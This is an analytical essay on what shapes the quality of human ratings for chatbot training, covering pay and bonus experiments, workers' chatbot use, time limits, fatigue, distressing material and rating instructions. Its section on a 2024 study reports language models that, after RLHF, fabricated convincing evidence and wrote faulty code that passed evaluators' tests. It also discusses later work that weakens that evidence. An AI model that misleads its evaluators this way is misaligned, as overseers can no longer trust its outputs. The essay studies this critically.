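Mason and Watts also varied how much they paid. Higher pay led people to do more tasks, but not to do them better. According to Hettiachchi and colleagues, Mason and Watts attributed this to anchoring, meaning that workers based their idea of fair pay on whatever the client offered. When asked afterwards what the task should have paid, workers named a figure above their actual pay, and better-paid workers named higher figures. Better-paid workers therefore felt no better rewarded and had no extra reason to try harder. Watts later presented similar data in a lecture to challenge the belief that big money ensures good work, according to The Pennsylvania Gazette's *The “Dark Matter” of Social Interaction*. However, results from tasks that pay a few cents are weak evidence for such a broad conclusion.

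An experiment on oDesk, a platform for longer jobs, had a similar result with hourly pay. As Ho and colleagues describe it, workers on $4 an hour did no better than workers on $3, but workers who accepted the job at $3 and then learned that they would get $4 did better.

Ho and colleagues got different results in their own experiments. They asked 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers to find the 20 spelling mistakes they had planted in an article of 500 to 700 words. All the workers accepted the job for 50 cents. Some were then told nothing about a bonus, some were told they would get an extra $1 whatever they found, and some were told they would get the extra $1 if they found 75% of the mistakes that other workers had found. The unconditional bonus and the accuracy bonus each led workers to find 1.3 more mistakes on average. Including the base pay, the accuracy bonus cost 97 cents per worker, compared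 with $1.50 for the unconditional bonus.

The researchers suspected that workers put more effort into flat-rate work because they did not believe the payment was guaranteed. A Mechanical Turk client could reject the work, pay nothing and damage the worker's approval rating. So the researchers told half the workers that finding a single typo would guarantee the basic payment. Among workers who were not offered a bonus, those with this guarantee found 1.5 fewer typos than those without it. An ordinary flat payment therefore already depended on performance, but workers had to guess how many typos were enough.

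Part of the quality of the data came from fear of rejection, which suggests that a vendor that stops threatening to withhold pay may need another way to keep standards up, such as feedback or training.

Ho and colleagues turned the idea into a model in which a worker chooses the quality q that maximises

p · P(base | q) + b · P(bonus | q) − c(q)

Here p is the basic payment, b is the bonus, c(q) is the cost of effort, and the probabilities are the worker's own guesses. Raising p makes good work more worthwhile only if the worker thinks good work is more likely to get paid. This may explain why earlier studies found no effect. Some used tasks so easy that people did them well even for low pay, and in others workers may have learned from the instructions how much was enough.

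The published differences imply that the unconditional dollar raised the number of typos found by about 1.5 even among workers with the guarantee, for whom the model predicts no change. Perhaps these workers did not quite trust the guarantee or were grateful for the dollar.

A second experiment, by Ho and colleagues, randomly assigned 800 workers to four pay schemes for a task of deciding whether pairs of pictures were identical. People who knew from the start that they would earn $1.50 did about as well as people who accepted the job for 50 cents and then learned they would get an extra dollar. Both groups did better than people who got only 50 cents. This counts against gratitude for an unexpected bonus as the cause, but workers may still have tried harder for a client who paid well.

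Higher pay can therefore improve quality without a bonus scheme. But these experiments tripled the pay, from roughly $6 an hour to $18 for someone working at the same speed, and the jobs took minutes, so they do not show that a raise of $2 an hour would make a full-time rater more accurate six months later.

### When an accuracy bonus works

Small bonuses mostly fail to improve the quality of work. When Ho and colleagues varied the bonus on a 50-cent proofreading job, 5 cents made no difference, but across all the amounts they tried, an extra dollar was associated with 1.4 more typos found. Shaw, Horton and Chen compared 14 incentive schemes in *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (2011) and found little variation in quality, but their accuracy bonuses were only 3 cents on a 30-cent job.

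*The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* (2013) found that the size of the bonus had no effect on its own. Every group was offered a bonus, and the smallest was 4 cents, four times the basic payment, so even that may have been enough to get people's full effort. But quality and effort rose when the second of two tasks carried a larger bonus than the first, and fell when it carried a smaller one. A vendor that cuts its bonuses between projects may therefore lose quality, even if a newcomer would be happy with the new rate.

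The target set for a bonus also affects how many typos workers find. Bonuses for finding 25% or 75% of the typos produced similar gains, but a bonus for finding 100% produced no clear gain, perhaps because some workers gave up. Workers who had to find "at least 5 typos" found 1.9 fewer than those who had to find 25% of what others had found. The article had 20 typos, so the two targets were roughly the same, but the second group may have guessed that they needed more than five.

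Even a generous bonus with a sensible target does not improve the work if the worker cannot do better by trying harder. Ho and colleagues compared the time people spent on each of four tasks with the quality of their work.

| Task | Did people who took longer do better? | Effect of a $1 accuracy bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Finding typos | Yes, 0.42 more typos per extra minute | 1.3 more typos found |
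| Comparing pictures | Yes, 0.17 more correct answers per extra minute | Better than every other pay scheme |
| Transcribing handwriting | No | No clear effect; workers without a bonus already got 95.2% of words right |
| Transcribing heavily accented speech | No | No clear effect; workers without a bonus got 75.4% of words right |

The handwriting task left little room for improvement. The speech task left plenty, but higher pay did not help people make out words they could not understand. Time spent correlated with quality, but this may be because diligent people are also more skilled. Still, a client can run a small, cheap pilot at a flat rate to see whether slower workers do better.

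Rating chatbot answers involves both kinds of work. A rater checking whether ibuprofen is safe for a kidney patient can find more errors by reading more sources, much like the proofreaders. A rater who has to judge a derivation without knowing any physics is closer to someone listening to an accent they can't follow. When GlobalLogic told raters to stop skipping prompts outside their expertise, an accuracy bonus could not have given them the knowledge they lacked.

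Workers must also believe they will get the bonus. In their face-boxing experiment, Hettiachchi and colleagues scored accuracy from 0 to 100 by how closely each worker's boxes overlapped with the correct ones, with zero for a missed face. Accuracy was 73.7 under a fixed price of 16 cents for pictures with up to seven faces and 44 cents for pictures with more. It was only 59.5 under a scheme that paid 4 cents up front and the rest afterwards, according to how many faces the worker had boxed correctly. For a picture with 12 faces, a worker had to accept a 4-cent job and trust a stranger to pay the other 44 cents. The researchers think many workers were unwilling, even though the account offering the job had a 99% approval rate.

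They also tried setting the price of each picture in advance at 4 cents per face, which removes most of the need for trust. This scored 69.1, still below the fixed price. Workers could see which pictures paid best and did the crowded ones first. The result counts against the recommendation to pay more for complex items, at least where workers can pick their tasks.

Visible check items were the only method that scored higher than the fixed price. They scored 75.5 when workers who did badly received a warning and 74.7 when those who did well received a bonus, a difference small enough to be chance. But the fixed-price result came from only 24 workers, so a few unusual people could have shifted it.

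### Paying raters to agree

Most preference labels have no answer key to base a bonus on, so a client might reward agreement with other raters instead. Two schemes of this kind did best in Shaw, Horton and Chen's comparison. One penalised workers for disagreeing with others. The other, Bayesian truth serum, had workers predict others' answers and rewarded answers that turned out to be more common than predicted. Each scheme added almost half a correct answer to an average of 2.08, according to the researchers' summary in Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011). Purely social and psychological incentives had no measurable effect.

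Those questions had correct answers. On a matter of taste, a rater who is paid for agreeing with others loses money by being honest if they prefer the shorter of two answers but expect most people to choose the longer one. The truth serum is meant to remove the temptation to lie, but few workers can understand the formula.

Madjiheurem, Sintsova and Pu (2016), in *Qualitative Framing of Financial Incentives*, therefore tried describing such bonuses in plain English. They asked 1,135 workers to name the main emotion in each of ten tweets, for 50 cents and a possible 10-cent bonus, and described the bonus in six ways. The wording made no difference on easy tweets. Workers agreed most on sarcastic or confusing tweets when the bonus was for answers that "both agree with those of other workers and at the same time novel", and least when it was for showing additional effort.

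The researchers counted an answer as correct if enough of the other workers had chosen it, so the experiment cannot show that anyone understood the sarcasm better. It also cannot show whether offering a bonus works better than offering none, because every group had the chance of one.

### Who takes the job

Ho and colleagues assigned workers to pay schemes at random, which is the right way to test whether money makes a given person try harder, but it hides the effect of pay on who applies. As pay falls, fewer people will accept the work, and those who remain may differ from those who leave. A pharmacist who would never consider a $15-an-hour task might take one at $100 and catch a dangerous dose that a layperson would miss even with a bonus.

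Over months, this effect could easily be larger than any change in effort, but it is harder to measure. GlobalLogic had two wage scales for the same job, but the better-paid raters had often joined earlier and had more practice, so comparing the two groups' accuracy would not isolate the effect of pay, even if GlobalLogic released the figures. High rates also attract people with rented accounts, so a client that pays more has to spend more on checking who is doing the work.

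### Chatbots as a way to work faster

A rater paid per task can now work faster by pasting the two answers into a chatbot and copying its verdict, without even skimming them. The $3 comparison might then take three minutes and earn her $60 an hour, but the client gets a model's judgement instead of the human one it paid for. On an hourly wage without a quota, the chatbot would save her effort but earn her nothing extra.

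Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, made the best-known early estimate of how many crowd workers use language models for their tasks. They asked Mechanical Turk workers to summarise research abstracts, and inferred from keystrokes and a text classifier that 33% to 46% had used a language model. They pointed to the workers' financial incentive to complete more tasks. The estimate may not hold for other tasks or for current work, because chatbots summarise well and both chatbots and workers' habits have changed since.

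For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) collected 250 responses to a survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025, for a fixed payment equivalent to $15 an hour. They suspected a respondent of using a chatbot if the person admitted it, copied questions and pasted in text from elsewhere, or pasted at least as often as there were written questions. These criteria flagged 8% of respondents to the standard survey on Prolific, a platform popular with academic researchers, and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. All respondents had approval rates above 98%, so the usual filter on past approval did not keep chatbot users out.

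Both platforms paid the same fixed price for the same survey, so piece rates alone cannot explain these results. The difference must come from who uses each platform and how it polices them. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk respondents shared closely related internet addresses, which may mean that some were working together. On Prolific, doubling both the length of the survey and the pay did not increase suspected use.

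The suspected users did not finish sooner either. They took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else, though the difference was not statistically significant. If they were trying to earn more per hour, they may have had several surveys open at once, taking longer over each but finishing more in a day. The percentages also imply that 41 of the 46 suspected users were on Mechanical Turk, so the comparison is partly between one platform's workers and the other's.

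Researchers still often treat speed as a sign of chatbot use. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 155 researchers conducted between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed chatbot text, and 28 of those 44 counted unusually fast completion as a sign of it. Seventeen had rejected submissions, which can mean that an honest worker loses pay and reputation because of a guess. Two respondents thought that fair pay, meaningful tasks and enough time made chatbot use less common. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but nobody in either study tested it by varying the hourly rate.

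Technical barriers also have drawbacks. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, they still suspected at least 27.5% of respondents of using a chatbot, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policy. Both studies concern written answers, where the style can reveal that a chatbot was used. A rater who asks a chatbot which of two answers to click on leaves no text to examine.

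## Time limits, fatigue and distressing material

Raters who don't use a chatbot can still save time by checking less, and several say their deadlines leave them no choice. In 2023, Google's contractors had as little as three minutes to audit an answer from its chatbot Bard, later renamed Gemini. *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023) draws on internal documents and interviews with six of the workers, who judged answers on subjects from medication doses to state laws without specific expertise. Under the guidelines, they were to look for misleading content using what they already knew or a quick web search, and they did not need to do a rigorous fact check to judge helpfulness. One example in the instructions concerned the right dose of lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure.

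Google replied that some workers may have been rating tone or presentation, not accuracy. It also disputed a claim by Ed Stackhouse, a rater at the vendor Appen, that software flagged people for taking too long. Three minutes is easier to defend for rating tone than for checking a drug dose, but a rater who judges only tone may still prefer an answer with the wrong dose.

In a Guardian article of 11 September 2025, raters at GlobalLogic gave similar accounts. One said that her time for a task had fallen from 30 minutes to 15, in which she had to read, check and rate about 500 words. Another recalled being told to "just get the numbers done". In AWU-CWA and TechEquity's survey, workers whose tasks were timed often made the same complaint. However, experiments that vary the time allowed have had quite different results depending on the task.

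### Tasks that survive a short limit

In *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments* (2016), Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues asked crowdworkers whether documents were relevant to a topic and made each document disappear after a set time. They compared the answers with those of professional assessors. The time limits did not reduce quality, and answers were best when workers had 25 to 30 seconds per document. People can usually tell whether a page is about a topic by skimming it, so the limits may mainly have stopped workers from losing focus or second-guessing themselves.

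People need even less time to recognise an image. In *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work*, Lim, Larson and colleagues (2024) showed 30 people 250 photographs of dogs and asked them to identify each dog's breed from ten options. The participants studied examples and passed an untimed test before they started. Each photograph vanished after 0.1, 1 or 2.5 seconds, depending on the group, but participants could take as long as they liked to answer.

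| Viewing time | Average accuracy | Accuracy when the dog was small in the picture |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 88.3% | 68.8% |
| 1 second | 97.8% | 95.0% |
| 2.5 seconds | 96.0% | 88.1% |

The researchers suggest that boredom explains the dip at 2.5 seconds, since participants could not answer before the time was up. The dip could also be chance, because each group had only ten people. No group had unlimited time, so the researchers compared their results with an older set of untimed labels. Those labels came from people sorting blurry pictures into categories such as frogs and trucks, so they are weak evidence of how well people would label dog breeds without a time limit.

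Voting made up for most of the errors. When the researchers drew three participants at random from the 0.1-second group and kept only the images on which at least two agreed, the agreed label was right 99.6% of the time. But only 161 of the 250 images met that condition on average, compared with 212 in the one-second group. A client could show all the images briefly and spend extra time only on those without such agreement.

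*Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work* also concludes that workers prefer shorter limits, which is doubtful. The evidence is a mood questionnaire that asked people how they generally feel. The reported test statistic is 737, but with 30 people this test cannot give a value above 29, so the analysis must have counted each person many times. Six of the ten people in the fastest group complained that the pictures went by too quickly.

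Some designs expect workers to make mistakes and correct for them in software. *Visual Intelligence through Human Interaction* (2021) describes an interface that streams pictures past a worker, who presses a key when she sees, for example, a dog. Workers often react a few pictures late, so the software combines key presses from several of them to infer which picture each press was meant for. On several yes-or-no labelling tasks, this was about ten times faster than the usual approach.

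Studies that only record how long people take cannot show whether more time helps. In *Much Ado About Time* (2016), a study of video labelling, slower workers found slightly more of what they were looking for, but the correlation was only 0.23, so time accounted for about 5% of the variation between workers. *Time-Sensitive Bayesian Information Aggregation for Crowdsourcing Systems* (2015) looked at 13 tasks in which workers matched a name to the right entry in a database. Slower workers did clearly better on three tasks and clearly worse on two. A slow worker may be opening the source to check an ambiguous name, or may be stuck. In the untimed picture study that Lim and colleagues used for comparison, 95% of participants spent longer on average on the images they got wrong than on those they got right.

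### Why long answers need more time

Recognising a dog is more or less one act, and looking for longer adds little once it is done. Checking a long answer is a series of separate acts. The rater must read the text, pick out the factual claims, look each one up and then decide how much any error matters. If reading and scoring take f minutes and each claim takes c minutes to look up, the number of claims she can check in an allotted time T is

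n = (T − f) / c

Suppose that a rater needs two minutes to read a 500-word answer, three to score it and explain the score, and a minute and a half to look up each claim. In 30 minutes she can check 16 claims. In 15 minutes she can check only six, because reading and scoring still take five minutes. If the answer contains 12 claims and one is false, 30 minutes is enough to find it, but with 15 minutes she has a 50% chance of missing it if she picks claims at random. With a three-minute limit she could check nothing. A good rater would improve her odds by starting with the claims that look suspicious, though a chatbot's errors are often worded as confidently as the rest of its answer.

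The clearest evidence on long texts comes from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a reading test for which hired writers set multiple-choice questions on stories and articles. The texts averaged about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words, which would take a typical reader about 16 minutes. In one condition, five people read each question and its four possible answers, then had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and another five seconds to answer. Most of the five chose wrongly on 49.9% of the 6,737 questions. When new readers answered a sample of the questions with no time limit, the majority answer of three readers was right 93.5% of the time.

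The gap is that large partly because writers earned bonuses for questions that careful readers got right and skimmers got wrong, so it doesn't mean that a tight limit would spoil half of all ratings. The skimmers were trying, since they earned 20 cents for each correct answer and did well on easy questions that the researchers had planted to catch careless workers. Voting is a much weaker safeguard here than it was for the dogs, because on half the questions at least three of the five people picked a wrong option.

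A little more time may not help much either. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022) tested whether short arguments for and against an answer helped people who had not read the whole passage. Some participants complained that 60 seconds was too short to read the arguments. The researchers raised the limit to 90 seconds for half of the next batch, which increased accuracy only slightly, and later tried 120 seconds. The extra time helped most when people had the passage and no arguments. These trials are a poor test of what an adequate limit would do, because even two minutes is far too short to read a text of several thousand words.

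What happens when time runs out also affects the data. In *HoT* (2025), people had two minutes to judge whether a model's step-by-step reasoning led to a correct answer. If they took longer, the researchers recorded a verdict of "incorrect". That is defensible in an experiment, but a developer who trained a model on such labels would be penalising answers for being slow to check. If the task expires instead, the developer loses the judgement.

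### When the wrong answer is persuasive

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) seemed to show that training on hurried human judgements could make the problem worse. The researchers gave a model questions from *QuALITY*, each with the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and had it choose one and argue for it. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes with the passage to decide which answer was right. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a model's program worked, and could run it on their own test cases. The researchers compared answers from before and after RLHF.

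The models barely improved at either task, but people approved of their output more often. The table shows how often evaluators accepted a wrong answer.

| Task and source of the reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading questions, reward model built on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

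After RLHF, the models made up more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. Their faulty programs were harder to read but passed all the tests the evaluators wrote. With the first reward model, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of the reading questions, which is worse than chance.

The result became a standard warning about RLHF, but later work has undermined part of it. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward model was never given the story that the question was about, so it could reward an answer for sounding right but couldn't check whether it was. The training code also cut the stories so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, at least 86% of the questions were unanswerable from what remained, so the model being trained could do little except guess and argue well.

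When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model, RLHF raised its accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the gap between reward and correctness disappeared. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, it learned almost nothing. However, it did not get worse at the task as its reward rose, so the original result may also have depended on the older model. They tested only the general reward model on the reading task and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. They do not dispute that training for human approval can create an incentive to mislead.

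So the 2024 study is weak evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people, but its measurements of the evaluators are more reliable. Regardless of how the model became persuasive, experienced readers with three minutes each accepted about two-thirds of its wrong answers. The readers used the full three minutes both before and after RLHF, which suggests they could have used more. But Wen and colleagues gave everyone the same limit, so their study cannot show how many errors extra time would have prevented.

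### Fatigue and breaks

*A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2017) found that the quality of crowdworkers' annotations stayed remarkably steady over time, although most people would expect it to decline with fatigue. The study examined nine million annotations from Mechanical Turk, many of them by people who had repeated the same kind of task for weeks or months. Each person's first five tasks predicted the quality of their later work well.

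In a separate experiment, the same researchers varied the quality standard workers had to meet. Most of those who fell short left instead of improving. This points to a limit of the main finding, because people on Mechanical Turk can stop when they are tired, and the data contain only the work they chose to do. An employee with a quota and four hours left in her shift cannot stop so easily. The tasks were also short and about pictures, and none involved checking long answers.

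In Lim and colleagues' dog experiment, accuracy also stayed mostly steady within a session, although two people in the fastest group got worse at around the same point. The researchers plotted only five people per group, and the whole study took less than 45 minutes. In *HoT*, by contrast, some participants answered properly for most of a ten-question quiz and then clicked at random to finish sooner. The researchers discarded every answer that took under five seconds. The random clicking looks more like impatience than exhaustion, but either would give a client the same bad labels.

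Fatigue may also reduce speed before it reduces accuracy. The senior manager in India who said that nobody keeps up their first-hour pace all day was complaining about output. A tired worker who can slow down may stay accurate, but if her allotted time stays the same all day, she has to work less carefully. No published experiment appears to have tested this by having raters assess long answers for a full shift under different time limits.

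*Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning* (Mortágua, 2025) found that software reduced labelling errors when it took mood and tiredness into account in assigning tasks. However, the annotators were simulated, and the simulation made tired ones 2% or 4% worse. The result shows that the software could exploit a fatigue effect of that size if one exists, but a simulation cannot establish whether it does in real annotators.

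Most trials of short breaks have not measured accuracy on difficult judgements. Dai, Rzeszotarski and colleagues (2015), in *And Now for Something Completely Different*, interrupted long runs of crowdwork with brief entertainment. Workers stayed longer, and the quality of their work did not change. Although this does not show that breaks prevent errors, it gives vendors a good reason to offer them, since keeping a trained rater is cheaper than finding a new one.

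*Brief and Rare Mental "Breaks" Keep You Focused* (Ariga and Lleras, 2011) reports a laboratory experiment in which people watched a screen for about 50 minutes and responded to an occasional target. Performance fell over time, except among people who twice switched briefly to a different task. The experiment is closer to moderating a stream of mostly harmless posts than to comparing two essays, so the finding may apply to only some data work.

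Workers on piece rates lose earnings when they take breaks. At $15 an hour, a five-minute break every hour costs a worker $1.25 an hour, or $50 over a 40-hour week. AFP reports that an association of data labellers in Kenya wants a code of conduct that would guarantee the right to take breaks, along with psychological support for people exposed to harmful content.

### What distressing material does to workers

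Contractors told Alba that they had come across bestiality, war footage, child sexual abuse material and hate speech while assessing the quality of Google's products. Some had not signed up to review such material. Accenture, a consulting firm, supplied workers to write sample answers for Bard, then briefly moved them to reviewing obscene and graphic prompts. It abruptly ended that project for the American team after one worker filed a complaint.

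Content moderators, who see far more of this material than most raters, have had the most thorough psychological assessments. In 2024, a Kenyan psychiatrist diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 former Facebook moderators from one office of the vendor Sama, and judged most of the cases severe. The assessments were for a lawsuit against Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta. People who sue are more likely to be unwell than their colleagues, so the figures do not give a rate for moderators in general.

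A survey outside the courts found less extreme but still worrying levels of distress. In *Content Moderator Mental Health, Secondary Trauma, and Well-being*, Spence and colleagues (2024) report that over a quarter of the moderators they surveyed had moderate to severe psychological distress. Those who saw distressing material more often had more symptoms, as one would expect if the material were the cause. Supportive colleagues and feedback about the value of the work seemed to reduce the effect. The survey measured distress only once, so some moderators may have been distressed before they started the job.

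The evidence on raters and annotators of AI output comes mostly from interviews. Four of the Kenyan workers who labelled abusive text for OpenAI told *Time* in 2023 that the work had scarred them, and one described recurring visions of a scene he had read. They were entitled to counselling but said that sessions were unhelpful and rare because of the pressure to be productive. Sama, their employer, said that therapists were available at any time. Both statements could be true, since workers may not use available counselling if it puts them behind on a quota.

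American raters often have less support than that. Most of the Google contractors Alba described could only call a hotline for advice, although some, including Accenture's, had health insurance. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 23% of respondents had health insurance through their employer. Therapy in the United States is expensive without insurance, so a hotline may be the only support many of the others have.

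### Blurred and grey images

Vendors can also reduce exposure by changing how the material looks. In *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*, Karunakaran and Ramakrishnan (2019) greyed or blurred images for working content reviewers and recorded review quality, review time and the reviewers' mood before and after. Grey images significantly reduced the emotional impact, but reviewers found fully blurred images hard to work with.

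Das, Dang and Lease (2020), in *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, tried to avoid that problem by letting people control the blur. They tested six designs on Mechanical Turk workers. In the interactive ones, an image started out blurred and the worker could reveal more of it if necessary. A blurred shape is often enough to recognise pornography, for instance, so the worker never has to see the details. These designs reduced the emotional impact without making workers slower or less accurate.

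Both trials support giving workers such tools, particularly since a grey filter costs almost nothing. But they measured mood over a short period, and nobody knows whether the tools prevent the disorders that doctors found in Kenya after months or years of exposure. The tools also don't help with text. A person who labels a description of abuse has to read it, and a reviewer of chatbot conversations may have to read the whole exchange to judge where it went wrong.

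There is little evidence that distress also makes labels worse, which weakens the argument that companies should protect workers for the sake of the data. The blurring trials recorded accuracy, but they cannot isolate the effect of distress, because blurring both spares the worker and hides part of the evidence. Unchanged accuracy could mean that the two effects cancelled out or that neither mattered. A direct test would compare the same people's judgements on neutral items before and after upsetting ones, but it would be hard to justify upsetting people for that purpose. A vendor could get better evidence by recording accuracy on check items as it rotates staff on and off distressing projects, ideally in a random order.

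Distress could plausibly numb a moderator, so that she lets more through, or frighten her, so that she flags anything resembling the worst thing she has seen. There is even less evidence that raters' states of mind consistently affect a trained model. The harm to the workers is much better documented, and it is reason enough to offer paid breaks, proper counselling and a grey filter, even if none of them improves the labels.

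## Who decides how a rating is made

Even well-paid, alert raters with enough time need to know what the client means by a good answer. The client can define this or leave it to their judgement. Clients and vendors also decide whether raters may decline tasks they don't understand, and what happens to a rater's answer when a colleague disagrees with it. Changing the instructions can cost much less than raising wages, and in one experiment it had a large effect on accuracy.

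### Clear rules and a vague standard

Legal scholars distinguish rules from standards. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, while a ban on driving at excessive speed is a standard. A rule takes more work to write than a standard but leaves less to whoever applies it. Economists who study law tend to favour rules when cases are frequent and similar, because the work of writing one rule then serves many cases. Labelling thousands of similar pictures meets both conditions.

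Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, tested the idea on 307 people from Prolific. All of them looked at the same 100 photographs of building entrances and judged whether each entrance was barrier-free for someone in a wheelchair. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of three sets of instructions, which stayed on screen throughout.

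The full rules required an entrance to have no steps, allowed a doorstep or kerb of up to 2 centimetres, and required a ramp to be safe, easy to use and fitted with a handrail. The incomplete rules left out the handrail and the 2-centimetre limit. The vague standard was a single sentence requiring that wheelchair users be able to get in without another person's help. About half the participants could earn a £3 bonus on top of their basic £4.50 if at least eight of ten randomly chosen answers were correct.

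| Instructions | Accuracy | Said the instructions "helped a lot" | Images that gave them trouble, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full rules | 85.6% | 56% | 14 |
| Incomplete rules | 76.8% | 40% | 16 |
| Vague standard | 74.9% | 43% | 18 |

The incomplete rules were barely better than the single sentence, but people took about as long to apply them as to apply the full rules. A vendor whose long guidelines omit the distinctions needed for hard cases may therefore pay for the extra time and get almost no benefit.

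The bonus affected accuracy much less than the instructions did. Accuracy was 80.1% among people who could earn the bonus and 78.2% among the rest. The group with both full rules and a bonus did best, at 86.7%, and the effect of the bonus was statistically significant only under full rules. This fits the finding from other bonus experiments that money helps only when people can do better by trying harder, because someone who doesn't know that a ramp needs a handrail can't learn it by studying the photograph longer.

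People spent longer on each image when they had the full rules or a bonus. They spent 2.95 seconds per image with the full rules and 2.56 with the standard, and 3.14 seconds with a bonus and 2.47 without one. The group with both the rules and the bonus took 3.4 seconds. At these rates, replacing the standard with the full rules on 1,000 images would add six and a half minutes of work and 107 correct labels. Offering the bonus would add 11 minutes and 19 correct labels, and the client would also have to pay the bonus. The full rules added almost no time per correct label, which took about 3.4 seconds under either set of instructions. The researchers did not measure the work of writing the rules, but a client has to do that only once.

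The instructions also affected people's chances of earning the bonus. Someone with the average accuracy of the full-rules group had an 84% chance of getting eight out of ten, compared with 52% for someone with the average accuracy of the vague-standard group. A vendor that gives raters vague guidelines and then suspends them for low scores on check items similarly penalises them for its guidelines.

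### Why the result may not carry over

One of the researchers made the answer key by applying the full rules, so people given the vague standard lost points for breaking rules they had never seen. They might reasonably have thought that a wheelchair user could get up a gentle ramp without a handrail alone, but the key counted that answer as wrong. Part of the gap between the groups therefore reflects how well the instructions conveyed the researchers' definition. Two researchers agreed on all 20 images they checked, but this is less reassuring if both already knew the rules.

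Laux and colleagues raise this objection and reply that people with the full rules still made mistakes, that the rules came from German building codes, and that differing interpretations of wheelchair access are undesirable. Their reply is convincing for building entrances, where a wrong label can send a wheelchair user to an entrance they can't use. People with the vague standard correctly labelled only 60% of the inaccessible entrances, compared with 76% under the full rules.

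It is much less convincing for contested judgements. Suppose a rater has to choose the less biased of two answers about abortion. There is no agreed standard for deciding this. A client could tell raters to prefer whichever answer gives both sides equal space, and they would probably follow that more consistently than a request to be fair. If the client also based its answer key on the rule, measured accuracy would rise too. But these gains would show only that the raters had learned the client's opinion of what counts as bias.

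The experiment was also an easy case for rules because the researchers picked photographs in which steps, ramps and handrails were clearly visible, and the task took under five minutes on average. They acknowledge that a vague standard may suit experts better, because it lets an expert such as a doctor use knowledge that whoever wrote the rules lacked.

### Google's rule against skipping

Until December 2024, GlobalLogic's raters could decide for themselves whether they knew enough to judge a specialist prompt. Their guidelines told anyone without "critical expertise", for instance in coding or maths, to skip the task, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which relied on TechCrunch's report of the internal guidance. GlobalLogic then told raters to stop skipping these prompts and to note any lack of expertise instead. They could still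 skip a task if much of the information was missing or if the content was harmful enough to require a special consent form. One contractor objected that skipping was supposed "to increase accuracy by giving it to someone better".

Letting raters skip prompts they can't judge could make preference labels much more accurate. Suppose one rater in five knows enough chemistry to compare two answers and picks the correct one 90% of the time. The other four can judge only the style, which in this example is unrelated to correctness, so they pick the correct answer half the time. If those four skip the prompt, 90% of the labels are right, compared with 58% if they all have to rate it. The second figure would be even lower if the wrong answer were usually better written.

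Google spokesperson Shira McNamara replied that raters also give feedback on style and format, according to Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024). She gave the same assurance about Google's algorithms that the company gave the Guardian. Google also told Engadget that the change should not necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters were to assess only what they understood, such as the formatting. Android Authority found this broadly plausible, but thought the change felt like lowering standards to process more data.

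Google's defence works if raters score format and accuracy separately, but not if they only make an overall choice between two answers, because that choice doesn't record which parts they understood. Google could solve this problem by using the notes to discard a non-expert's judgement of the chemistry and keep her judgement of the layout. It does not explain in its statement what it does with the notes.

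It is reasonable to object to unlimited skipping. Raters who are short of time tend to skip long and difficult items, and they could easily claim to lack expertise as an excuse. Some prompts might never be rated. But a vendor could send specialist prompts to people with the right knowledge, which is what the contractor thought skipping was for. The new rule avoids the extra cost of doing this by accepting judgements from people who say they are not qualified to make them.

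### Consensus meetings

Raters can also lose control of a rating after they have given it. In a September 2025 Guardian article, GlobalLogic raters described consensus meetings in which people who had rated an answer differently had to agree on one rating, and said the more forceful rater prevailed. Only a few workers gave this account, so it does not show how common such meetings were. But the meetings could produce perfect agreement without making the ratings any better.

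Suppose two raters answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They are both right on 64% of the questions and both wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%. On the other 32%, exactly one of them is right. If they meet to settle every disagreement, and w is the probability that the one who is right wins the argument, then

accuracy after the meetings = 0.64 + 0.32 · w

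If the raters resolve a disagreement by looking up the facts and settle on the right answer three times in four, accuracy rises from 80% to 88%. If the more forceful rater prevails and forcefulness is unrelated to being right, they settle on the right answer only half the time, so accuracy stays at 80% even though agreement rises from 68% to 100%. The meetings can also make the data worse. For example, if the forceful rater is right 70% of the time and the quiet one 90%, accuracy falls from an average of 80% to 70%.

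Recording only the final answer also hides which items were difficult. Before the meetings, the two equally good raters were right on 94% of the items they agreed on, and either rater was equally likely to be right on the third they disputed. If their original ratings had been kept, the client could have had a specialist check only the disputed items.

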